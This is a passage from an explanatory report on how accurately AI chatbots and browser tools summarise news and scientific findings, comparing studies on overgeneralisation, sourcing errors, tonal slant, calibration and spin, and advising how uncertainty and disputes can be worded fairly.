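Peters and Chin-Yee calculate from such figures that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The range comes from subtracting the original abstracts' 20% from DeepSeek's 46% and Llama's 93%. For the three Claude models they tested, the difference from the abstracts was not statistically significant.

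Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in every model tested with that request except Claude. Overall, it nearly doubled the odds, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 3.3 times. Nobody knows why, though Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that it might resemble what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant. They didn't test this. A user who adds "be accurate" to a request can't count on getting a more careful summary.

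They also compared the models' summaries with short ones that medical experts had written of the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The comparison leaves out Claude, which did better on abstracts, and the experts were writing for other experts. University press offices, which have reasons to exaggerate, might have done worse.

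"Nearly five times the odds" is itself easy to distort. In the paper's abstract, it becomes "nearly five times more likely", which most people would understand as five times as many. Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained broad conclusions, for example, five times the odds would mean about 68% of the models' summaries, a little over twice as many. The paper similarly reports a figure of 39 times for Llama 3.3, but the table shows 89% for Llama's summaries and 20% for the original abstracts, less than five times as many.

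The study also measures wording rather than distortion. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cases of obesity-related cancer. DeepSeek wrote "is associated", and the coders counted this as an overgeneralisation, though few readers would draw a different conclusion from it. Another abstract reported that two doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", which could lead readers to believe that the trial had settled whether it was safe. Some of the overgeneralisations in the 26% to 73% are therefore harmless, and the study doesn't show how many.

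The newest models in the study date from March 2025, and companies have since replaced them. The results are still a useful warning that newer models are not always more careful, because ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised more than the older models tested.

### What journalists found in chatbots' answers

When people ask a chatbot about the news, they usually let it find the sources and seldom give it a scientific abstract. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), another joint project with the BBC, tested this kind of use with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put questions such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, asking them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Then 271 journalists rated more than 3,000 answers without knowing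 which chatbot had written them.

The headline results come from the 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of them, where "significant" meant, for accuracy, that an error could materially mislead the reader. With minor issues included, the share was 81%. An answer could have several kinds of issue at once:

| Kind of significant issue | Share of answers |
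|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

The 45% therefore covers more than factual errors. Sourcing was the most common problem, and it includes answers that gave no links or linked to the wrong page. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three chatbots, so it raised the total considerably. The 20% and the 14% are more informative about whether short explanations distort a story.

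The EBU's toolkit gives examples of these problems. ChatGPT got the scope wrong when it wrote that there had been only seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe", when seven was the number for the UK alone. Copilot got the cause wrong when it linked Elon Musk's resignation as an adviser to Donald Trump to the public reaction to Musk's alleged Nazi salute, though nothing in the public record connected them. Copilot also left out context about the salvage of the yacht *Bayesian*. It did not mention that a diver had died during the preparations, which had delayed the work considerably.

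Copilot's answers were the most likely to be missing context, at 23%, compared with 10% to 13% for the other chatbots. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers. That fits the idea that shorter answers leave out more context, but the products differ in many other ways. A stronger test would be to ask one chatbot for answers of different lengths.

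The results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An average over 30 questions therefore depends heavily on how many of them have a simple answer.

The EBU and BBC have a stake in the findings, since chatbots use their reporting and may take their audience. But the journalists followed written criteria, and project teams checked every significant issue they reported. The chatbots also seem to have been improving. Between two rounds six months apart, the share of answers with a significant issue in the BBC's own results fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant gaps in context fell from 22% to 13%.

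The 45% figure was still in use after the models it measured had been replaced. ChatGPT's free version had already moved to a newer model when the study appeared in October 2025, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the figure in July 2026. More recent audits point to context as the persistent weakness. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement.

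### Browser summaries and the slant of the news

The most favourable results come from the study by Xia and colleagues. They tested the browser buttons and menus that summarise the open page. In February and March 2026, they had Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet summarise the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets, producing 41,331 summaries. A language model, GPT-5.5, then compared each summary sentence with the original article. Its judgements matched those of human judges 94% of the time in a sample of 880 sentences.

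In an average summary, the article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, and Chrome worst, with 76.6%. Accuracy was almost the same for left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

Xia and colleagues examined why 163 of the 880 sampled sentences lacked full support. Only nine contained a claim with no basis in the article. In 51, the summary attributed something to the wrong person or group, often by merging two people's statements into one. Another 37 overstated or overinterpreted what the article implied. At least 19 merely added correct background, for instance that two stock indexes were Indian.

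Some small simplifications changed the meaning. An article reported that Trump had "made few attempts" to reconcile with Nikki Haley, a rival for the Republican nomination, but in the summary he had made none.

The summaries also changed the articles' tone. GPT-5.2 rated the political slant of every article and summary. On average across the browsers, 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, while 95% of neutral articles got a neutral one. Summaries toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it in only 2% of the rest. They reduced fear in 21% of fearful articles but introduced it in 12% of the others, most often by stating a criticism or threat more directly and dropping the article's hedges.

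Whether a calmer summary distorts a story depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who asks what happened in Congress loses little if the summary leaves out the adjectives. But a mild summary of a furious column misleads someone who asks what the columnist thinks. Xia and colleagues make the related point that journalists use tone and emphasis to convey how urgent or important something is.

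The changes differed by party. Summaries softened 41% of the articles favourable to Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. After reading a small sample, Xia and colleagues concluded that part of the difference comes from how the articles were written. Writers often express support through framing and choice of quotations, which a summary easily loses, whereas criticism tends to be the substance of an article and survives.

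That doesn't fully explain the results for Edge, which reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Edge usually called its text a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles, compared with 1.9% for pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues think this may indicate a real bias. Their sample excludes Breitbart and ZeroHedge, two right-wing sites, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages.

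### How the three results fit together

One study found problems in nearly half of the answers, and another found that articles contradicted only one sentence in 40. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | EBU | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise a scientific text | Find sources and answer a news question | Summarise an open news article |
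| Judge | Trained coders | Journalists | A language model |
| Unit | The conclusions of a summary | A whole answer | One sentence |
| What counts as a fault | Broader wording than in the original | Anything that could materially mislead | Anything the article does not support |
| Models from | 2023 to March 2025 | May and June 2025 | February and March 2026 |

The unit alone accounts for much of the gap. The summaries in the browser study's sample averaged about ten sentences. If each sentence has a 2.5% chance of contradicting the article, and errors are independent of one another, the chance that a summary of ten sentences has at least one contradiction is

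1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

or 22%. A rate that looks negligible per sentence can therefore affect about one summary in five.

Errors are probably not independent, though. If 82.8% of sentences have full support, independence implies that 0.828¹⁰, or 15%, of ten-sentence summaries have full support throughout. In the study, the shares were 12% in Chrome, 25% in Edge and 42% in Comet, an average of about 26%. Errors seem to cluster in some summaries, but differences in length could also produce this pattern. The share of summaries with a contradiction is therefore likely to be somewhat below 22%. Edge was the most accurate browser per sentence, but Comet had a much larger share of fully supported summaries, so the ranking of the browsers depends on whether sentences or summaries are counted.

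This 22% isn't directly comparable to the 20% of answers that had significant accuracy problems in the EBU's study. Many contradictions in the browser summaries were minor, such as a plural in place of a singular, while the journalists counted only errors that could materially mislead. The tasks also differ in difficulty, because a browser already has the right article open, while a chatbot answering a question must first find its sources. Newer models may explain part of the difference too, but the two studies had no test in common, so their results can't show how much.

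The high rate of overgeneralisation in the scientific summaries is compatible with the browser results for a similar reason. Overstated or overinterpreted sentences made up only 4% of the browser study's sample. But a summary of a scientific paper usually gives the main finding in one sentence, which is the one most people remember. A ten-sentence summary whose only error is an overly broad conclusion would score 90% in the browser study, but Peters and Chin-Yee would count it as a failure.

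The methods differ most in how they treat omissions. Xia and colleagues checked whether the article supported what was in the summary, so leaving out a detail could not lower the score. "Visits fell by 12% after the charge began" would get 100%. Peters and Chin-Yee's coders would probably pass it too, since it is in the past tense, gives a number and recommends nothing. Of the three studies, only in the EBU's were judges asked whether an answer gave a non-expert enough context to understand it. A journalist answering that question might well have noticed that the sentence leaves the cause of the fall unclear, with no warning to the reader.

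## Saying how certain something is

The sentence "Visits fell by 12% after the charge began" sounds more certain than the study behind it. Wording that conveys more confidence than the evidence warrants is called false certainty. Adding "may" isn't enough to fix it, because a story can be uncertain in several ways, and each needs different words.

### What exactly is uncertain

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, use a coin to distinguish kinds of uncertainty. Before you flip it, nobody can know how it will land, because that depends on chance. After you flip it and cover it with your hand, the result is fixed but you don't know it, so you would still put the probability of heads at one half. If you suspect that the person who gave you the coin is a trickster, you also have reason to doubt that probability, because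 the coin may have two heads.

Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which is about a fact or number, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the evidence behind it. In the invented asthma story, the 95% interval of 1 to 11 fewer emergency visits per 10,000 children shows the direct uncertainty. The indirect uncertainty arises because the study was observational and covered a single city, and because researchers found no clear change in the other city.

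This interval covers only the direct uncertainty, though readers may assume that it covers everything that could be wrong. If a mild winter had caused the whole fall, the interval would still run from 1 to 11.

Chance matters most to someone thinking about one child. Emergency visits fell from 50 to 44 a year for every 10,000 children. Even if researchers proved that the charge caused the drop, a parent would learn almost nothing about whether their own child will need an emergency visit next year.

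The first thing writers tend to lose is indirect uncertainty, meaning doubt about the quality of the evidence. Van der Bles and colleagues cite as an example the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons. An official inquiry later found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the dossier had dropped or obscured the original secret assessments' warnings about the limits of the intelligence.

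### Twelve per cent or six in 10,000

"12% fewer visits" is a relative change, and "6 fewer visits per 10,000 children" is an absolute one. Risk communicators generally recommend giving the absolute change, because a relative change doesn't show how common the problem was. A fall from 5,000 to 4,400 visits per 10,000 children would also be 12%, but it would mean 600 fewer visits per 10,000 children, not 6.

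In 1995, British authorities warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues explain in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007) that the risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women who had heard only the relative figure stopped taking the pill, and unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed.

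Absolute numbers can mislead in the other direction by making an effect look trivial. In a city with 500,000 children, 6 fewer visits per 10,000 would mean 300 fewer a year. The safest short form gives both rates with the same base, as in "from 50 to 44 per 10,000 children a year", so readers can see the starting point and the change. A chatbot can add the range in a few more words, as in "6 fewer, with a range of 1 to 11 fewer".

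### Standard phrases and what readers make of them

A range can't express indirect uncertainty, so writers need words for it. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, uses standard phrases tied to the quality of the evidence. Its reviewers rate that quality with a system called GRADE, based on the risk of bias, how precise the results are, whether studies agree, how directly they address the question, and whether unwelcome results may have gone unpublished. The phrases below come from *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of medical reviews that follows the system.

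| Certainty of the evidence | Standard phrase | Applied to the asthma story |
|---|---|---|
| High | "reduces" | The charge reduces emergency visits. |
| Moderate | "probably reduces" | The charge probably reduces emergency visits. |
| Low | "may reduce" | The charge may reduce emergency visits. |
| Very low | "very uncertain" | The effect of the charge on emergency visits is very uncertain. |

Cochrane's fuller list, which *There is life beyond the statistical significance* reproduces, also accounts for the size of the effect. A small but important effect backed by moderate evidence is described as "probably reduces slightly". This wording separates the size of an effect from how sure anyone is about it, which people easily confuse.

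GRADE usually starts observational studies at low certainty, so the asthma finding would be worded as "may reduce". The wide interval and the conflicting result from the other city could lower the rating further, to "very uncertain". Reviewers might well disagree about whether to lower it, but none could justify writing "reduces".

Phrases that express certainty can have fixed meanings for the people who write them, but most readers have never seen the definitions. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

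Ordinary readers also differ about what "likely" and "unlikely" mean, and they can be wrong in a consistent direction. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found that people in 24 countries generally took the panel's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. People's interpretations were more accurate when the number appeared next to the words. A chatbot that has a probability should therefore give it along with the word.

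The quality of evidence usually can't be given as such a number, and the best wording for it is still unsettled. In two randomised trials, *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) compared GRADE's language with plainer phrases for a finding that wearing glasses may slightly reduce the chance of catching COVID-19. "Not very confident" seemed easier to understand than "moderate uncertainty", but the differences were modest. Both versions put the reasons for the doubt under a separate tab, and nobody knows how many participants opened it.

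### Ten claims marked "probably"

A chatbot uses "probably" well if the claims it marks that way turn out to be true about as often as it means the word to imply. This match between stated confidence and actual accuracy is called calibration. Suppose a chatbot uses "probably" to mean 70%, and someone checks ten claims it marked this way. If seven are true, the result matches the stated confidence. If only four are true, the chatbot looks overconfident, and if all ten are true, it looks underconfident.

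Ten claims are too few to show whether a chatbot is well calibrated, and a news reader learns very little from one "probably" that turned out wrong. If the claims are independent, a perfectly calibrated chatbot that is 70% confident in each of ten claims would get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time, though it would get between five and nine right about 92% of the time. Testing calibration properly takes hundreds of claims, which is why researchers use large sets of questions with known answers.

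A chatbot can be well calibrated and still not show readers which claims are doubtful. Suppose it makes 20 claims. Ten are well established and all true, and ten are doubtful, of which seven are true. If it puts "probably" in front of all 20, it is right 85% of the time, which many people would accept as a fair meaning of the word. But readers can't tell the solid claims from the doubtful ones, just as they couldn't if it had hedged nothing. The hedge would help them only if the chatbot left it off the solid claims.

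In the asthma story, the first "may" in "Traffic fumes may worsen asthma, and the charge may have reduced emergency visits" is wrong, because scientists agree that traffic fumes worsen asthma. It also makes the second "may" look like a habit of style rather than a sign of real doubt.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to answer questions and give the probability that they were right. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. This nine-point gap averages out larger errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, and most were underconfident on easy ones about science.

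Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, so that they could vary the difficulty without changing the subject. The models then gave the probability that their guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, their average estimate was 34%, but the true figure was about 10% according to official life tables.

Some models hardly adjusted their confidence. Claude Haiku 3 stated 80% confidence on average, but its guesses had a 53% chance of being close, and its overconfidence grew almost one for one with the difficulty of the question. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better, with an average confidence of 53.5% against a true 54.2%. All 11 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the test asked for numbers, which chatbots seldom give unprompted when they explain the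 news.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

There is a serious argument for keeping quiet about uncertainty. People dislike uncertainty and may see admitting it as a sign of incompetence. Opponents can quote the admission to discredit a sound finding. If the public then ignores good evidence on vaccines or air pollution, admitting the uncertainty has done harm. Many scientists and officials believe something like this, and journalists often leave uncertainty out.

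An older experiment seems to support them. In *Individual Uncertainty and the Uncertainty of Science*, Flemming, Feinkohl and colleagues (2015) gave 48 people an article about brain implants for severe depression. The treatment had helped six of seven patients, and the article mentioned that the study was small and had no control group. Readers who saw the findings as more tentative tended to rate the article as less credible, with a correlation of −0.42.

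But all 48 people read the same article, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without the caveats. The readers who noticed the caveats may also have been right to trust the study less. A study of seven patients with no control group is weaker evidence than a large trial, so an article that led everyone to trust it completely would have misled them.

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) later varied the caveats and asked separately about trust in the number and trust in its source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports their four online experiments, with 4,249 people in total. Participants read short news-like texts on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only a figure, while others also saw a range or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

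The table shows the pooled effects compared with the plain figure. The effects are measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people's answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Uncertainty given as | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
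| A statement in words | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The −0.03 is indistinguishable from zero. The −0.15 means that, if trust follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader who saw the range would trust the number more than one who saw only the figure about 46% of the time, compared with 50% if the range had no effect. For a reader who saw the statement in words, this falls to about 35%.

Single hedging words had almost no effect on how uncertain readers thought a figure was. People who read that unemployment had fallen "by an estimated 116,000" considered the figure no more uncertain than those who read "by 116,000". When the text said that a figure could be higher or lower, the choice between "slightly", "somewhat" and "a lot" also made no clear difference.

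Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test on the live *BBC News* website with 1,531 readers. Some read that unemployment had risen to an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". They regarded the figure as slightly more uncertain than readers who saw 3.9% alone did, but the researchers detected no loss of trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the pandemic. The figure was that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with a range from 10% to 34%. On a seven-point scale, giving the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points, and stating the uncertainty in words lowered it by 0.26. Only the statement in words measurably lowered trust in the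 source, by 0.12 points.

These experiments compared a precise range with a vague remark, so they don't show that numbers are always better than words. "It could be somewhat higher or lower" gives readers a reason to worry without telling them how much. Kerr and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against turning a known range into such a general statement. The experiments didn't test sentences that tell readers what the doubt is about, such as "The winter was mild, so the charge may not be the reason." According to *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022), researchers know little in general about how people react to doubts about the quality of evidence.

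Reviews of the wider research find small effects or none. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, with 23 of the studies showing no clear effect either way. They also criticise the field, because most studies used invented situations with no real communicator. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, even found a slight gain in credibility, of 0.09 standard deviations, when communicators admitted gaps in knowledge. (Telling people that experts disagree is a different matter.)

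An average near zero can hide opposite reactions. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* (2024) points out that admitting uncertainty may make a source seem more honest but less competent. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found that admitting uncertainty lowered trust more when the evidence agreed with what people already believed. Readers who favour the charge on older cars may therefore be the ones who least want to hear that the finding is uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern for attitudes to immigration, so this result needs repeating.

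Leaving out uncertainty can also damage trust later, if a confident claim turns out to be wrong. For *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people an invented announcement by a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. The finding was later overturned. Trust in the authority fell less if it had communicated uncertainty at the start. News explanations often carry this risk because many of them deal with early results.

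Overall, giving a range slightly reduces people's trust in the number, which is reasonable because the number is uncertain. It reduces their trust in whoever reports the number very little.

### What readers infer from a chatbot's wording

With a chatbot, it is also uncertain whether the model's own answer is right. A model with the article in front of it may have excellent grounds for saying "the study found a 12% fall", even if the study is weak evidence about the charge. "I'm confident that visits fell by 12%" could express confidence in the model's reading of the article or in the study's finding, and readers will probably assume the second.

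*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how well readers can judge whether a model's answer is right. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers. These probabilities are an imperfect but usable guide to its accuracy, though users don't normally see them. The researchers showed 301 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

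People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' ratings were higher for the right one about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Steyvers told UC Irvine (2025) that there is "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

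Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted long explanations most but were no better at spotting errors in them. They compared GPT-3.5 explanations of about 115 words with ones of about 34 words and with bare statements such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A", and did the same with two other models. Adding background to a news explanation can help readers understand it, but they may also take the extra length as evidence that the answer is right.

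A chatbot's wording can help readers judge how far to trust an answer. People trusted answers that began "I am sure" the most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" the least. When this wording matched the model's internal probability, readers judged the model's accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found this afterwards by selecting the ratings in which the wording happened to match. They also deliberately chose many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models are now old. Even with matched wording, participants didn't answer the questions more accurately themselves, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them a better one.

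A chatbot's tone may also affect how sure people are of themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed, even after they stopped using it.

Models sometimes sound less certain than they should. *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compared professional fact-checks of 1,498 false claims with articles by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The models' articles expressed less certainty, although the claims were false and a firm tone was justified. Part of this difference may come from the method. Each article got the score of its most certain paragraph, and the professionals' articles were more than twice as long, which gave them more chances at a high score.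 When the articles were of similar length, about 62% of 99 readers preferred the models' versions, often for their clear structure and neutral tone, so the less certain language evidently didn't put them off.

### When the source oversells its results

A chatbot can also pick up false certainty from the text it summarises. Medical researchers sometimes present a disappointing trial in a flattering way, which specialists call spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found spin in about 60% of the abstracts it examined from trials with no clear result on their main measure.

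Yun and colleagues used 30 abstracts of such cancer trials, each in two versions. In one example, both versions reported the same main result, which was compatible with the new treatment being somewhat better or somewhat worse than the old one. The original abstract concluded that the treatment was "at least as effective" and that the results slightly favoured it, while the version without spin concluded that it was "not more effective".

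The researchers asked 22 models how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. In an earlier study, cancer specialists had rated the treatments 0.71 points higher after reading the version with spin. The spin swayed every model more than it had swayed the specialists. Many models could recognise spin when asked to look for it, but this evidently didn't stop it from influencing them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified it correctly in 97% of cases, though the average was only 67%.

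The models then summarised both versions in language for ten-year-olds. Three of the models rated the treatments from these summaries alone, and all three gave higher ratings when the original had contained spin:

| Model that rated the summaries | Extra points for benefit when the original had spin |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.32 |

The spin must therefore have left some trace in the plain summaries. It is unclear how much this would mislead people, because no laypeople read the summaries. Spin swayed all the models tested, including the raters, more easily than it swayed specialists, and the size of the effect depended much more on which model rated the summary than on which model wrote it. All 22 models are also out of date.

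A summary can be faithful to an abstract's conclusion and still mislead, if that conclusion doesn't fit the abstract's own figures. This differs from the overgeneralisation that Peters and Chin-Yee measured, where the summary's claims were broader than the abstract's. A careful chatbot would base its summary on the results, and would do the same with a press release that announces a "breakthrough" but reports modest numbers. Yun and colleagues found that suitable instructions can reduce the influence of spin.

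### Giving the reason for the doubt

A chatbot that says only "I'm not sure" warns readers to be careful without saying what to be careful about. Researchers in automated fact-checking, where a model judges a claim against several pieces of evidence, have begun asking models to explain their uncertainty. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes a method that looks for the passages behind a model's uncertainty, such as two pieces of evidence that contradict each other. The model then writes an explanation that refers to those passages. People who compared the two found these explanations more helpful than ones produced by a simple request.

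In the asthma story, "It is uncertain whether the charge works" would become "It is uncertain whether the charge works, because visits fell in one city but a study in another found no clear change." Readers of the longer sentence can ask how the two cities differ or look up the other study.

Sun also warns that an explanation can be readable and convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. A chatbot might cite the conflicting studies because that sounds reasonable, when its low confidence had some other cause. This mismatch would be a serious fault if the user had asked about the model. Someone who only wants to understand the news can mostly ignore it if the studies really do conflict, because the stated reason is about the evidence, which anyone can check.

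A short version of the asthma finding should therefore give the absolute change with its range, use "may" only for the claim that is in doubt, and name the reason for the doubt. Two sentences are enough:

"After one city began charging a fee for older cars, children's emergency visits for asthma fell by about 6 a year for every 10,000 children (range 1 to 11). The charge may be the reason, but the study could not rule out other causes, such as a mild winter. A study in another city found no clear change."

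## Describing a dispute fairly

Whether people dispute a claim is a separate question from how certain it is. A short answer about a dispute therefore has to include both how strong the evidence is and what people disagree about.

Suppose another city is considering a charge on older cars, like the one in the invented asthma story, and a resident asks a chatbot what the argument is about. It involves at least three questions, and a fair answer treats them differently.

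### Settled questions, open questions and questions of values

Scientists agree that traffic fumes worsen asthma, so that question is settled. If some residents deny it at a public meeting, a chatbot can report their denial, but the denial doesn't make the science less certain.

Whether the first city's charge reduced children's emergency visits is an open question. Researchers who know all the evidence could reasonably disagree, though better studies could settle the question.

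Whether the charge is fair to people on low incomes is a question of values. It has factual parts, such as how many poor households own an older car. But two people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about who should pay for cleaner air.

A short answer tends to go wrong in a different way on each:

| Question | Typical error | Example of the error | Fairer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do traffic fumes worsen asthma? | False balance | "Opinion is split on whether traffic fumes worsen asthma." | "Scientists agree that traffic fumes worsen asthma, though some residents doubt it." |
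| Did the charge reduce visits? | False consensus | "Research shows that the charge protects children." | "Visits fell in one city, but the charge may not be the reason." |
| Is the charge fair? | A value judgement presented as a finding | "The study shows that the charge is worth the cost to drivers." | "Residents disagree about whether poorer drivers should have to pay." |

False balance means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. False consensus is the opposite error of suggesting that experts agree when they don't. A single word can add a value judgement, as in "visits fell by *only* 12%" or "a *modest* fee".

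These questions are easy to mix up because people often argue about one when they care about another. A van owner who thinks the charge is unfair may attack the hospital figures, and a campaigner who wants cleaner air may insist that the figures prove the charge works. A chatbot can keep the questions apart without writing much:

"Scientists agree that traffic fumes worsen asthma. It is less clear whether charging older cars helps, because asthma visits fell in one city but a study in another found no clear change. Residents also disagree about whether the charge is fair to people on low incomes."

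### False balance in the news

Reporters often quote one person from each side, partly because they can't judge who is right. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Boykoff and Boykoff examined how this habit affected coverage of climate change. They analysed 340 news articles, sampled from those that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. In 53% of them, the view that humans were contributing to global warming got roughly as much attention as the view that natural changes alone could explain it. Another 35% included both views but emphasised the human contribution. During those years, government-commissioned scientific assessments became steadily more confident that humans were warming the climate.

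That imbalance has since shrunk. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), McAllister and colleagues looked at nearly 5,000 newspaper articles published in five countries between 2005 and 2019, and judged that about 90% represented the human role in climate change accurately.

Neither study measured how readers interpreted the articles. Koehler tested readers' perceptions in experiments reported in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). All participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of several questions. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the paired comments thought the experts agreed less, and distinguished less clearly between questions on which nearly all the experts agreed and questions that divided them. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed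 enough on the near-unanimous questions to guide government policy.

This happened even though they could see the full count. So a chatbot can't assume that saying "most experts agree" will cancel the impression left by two matching quotations or two equally long bullet points.

Dunwoody, a journalism scholar, proposed in *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting* (2005) that reporters don't have to decide who is right, but should find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell their readers. They can still quote a dissenter, as long as readers learn how few experts share that view.

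### Conspiracy theories and state propaganda

Chatbots face the same problem when someone asks about a false claim. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) tested how they respond to conspiracy theories. In November 2024, the researchers asked questions as a casually curious user might. They tested Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, two versions of ChatGPT, and Grok, including a "Fun Mode" that has since disappeared from Grok's menu. The questions covered five old theories, such as the claim that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and four from that year's news.

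The researchers then coded roughly 600 answers for ten features, including "bothsidesing", which meant presenting a conspiracy theory and verified information as equals. Most chatbots called the theories conspiracy theories and countered them with facts, in 73% of answers to neutral questions and 78% of answers to leading ones, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" Leading questions therefore didn't make the answers worse. Grok treated the theories as equal to verified information far more often than the others, especially in Fun Mode. It joked that the truth "remains elusive" when asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election.

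All the chatbots tended to entertain several possibilities about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. FitzGerald and colleagues consider this a weakness in the companies' safeguards but also attribute it to the many "genuinely open questions" about the killing. If some of those questions are open, mentioning more than one possibility isn't automatically false balance. The researchers also coded answers strictly. They counted one ChatGPT answer as bothsidesing because it mentioned the CIA in its first sentence, before naming Lee Harvey Oswald, even though it later said there was no concrete evidence for the theory.

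The chatbots in that audit are now two years old. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a July 2026 test. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. NewsGuard then asked the six most commonly used chatbots in the United States all 30 questions.

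An answer counted as a debunk only if it met three conditions:

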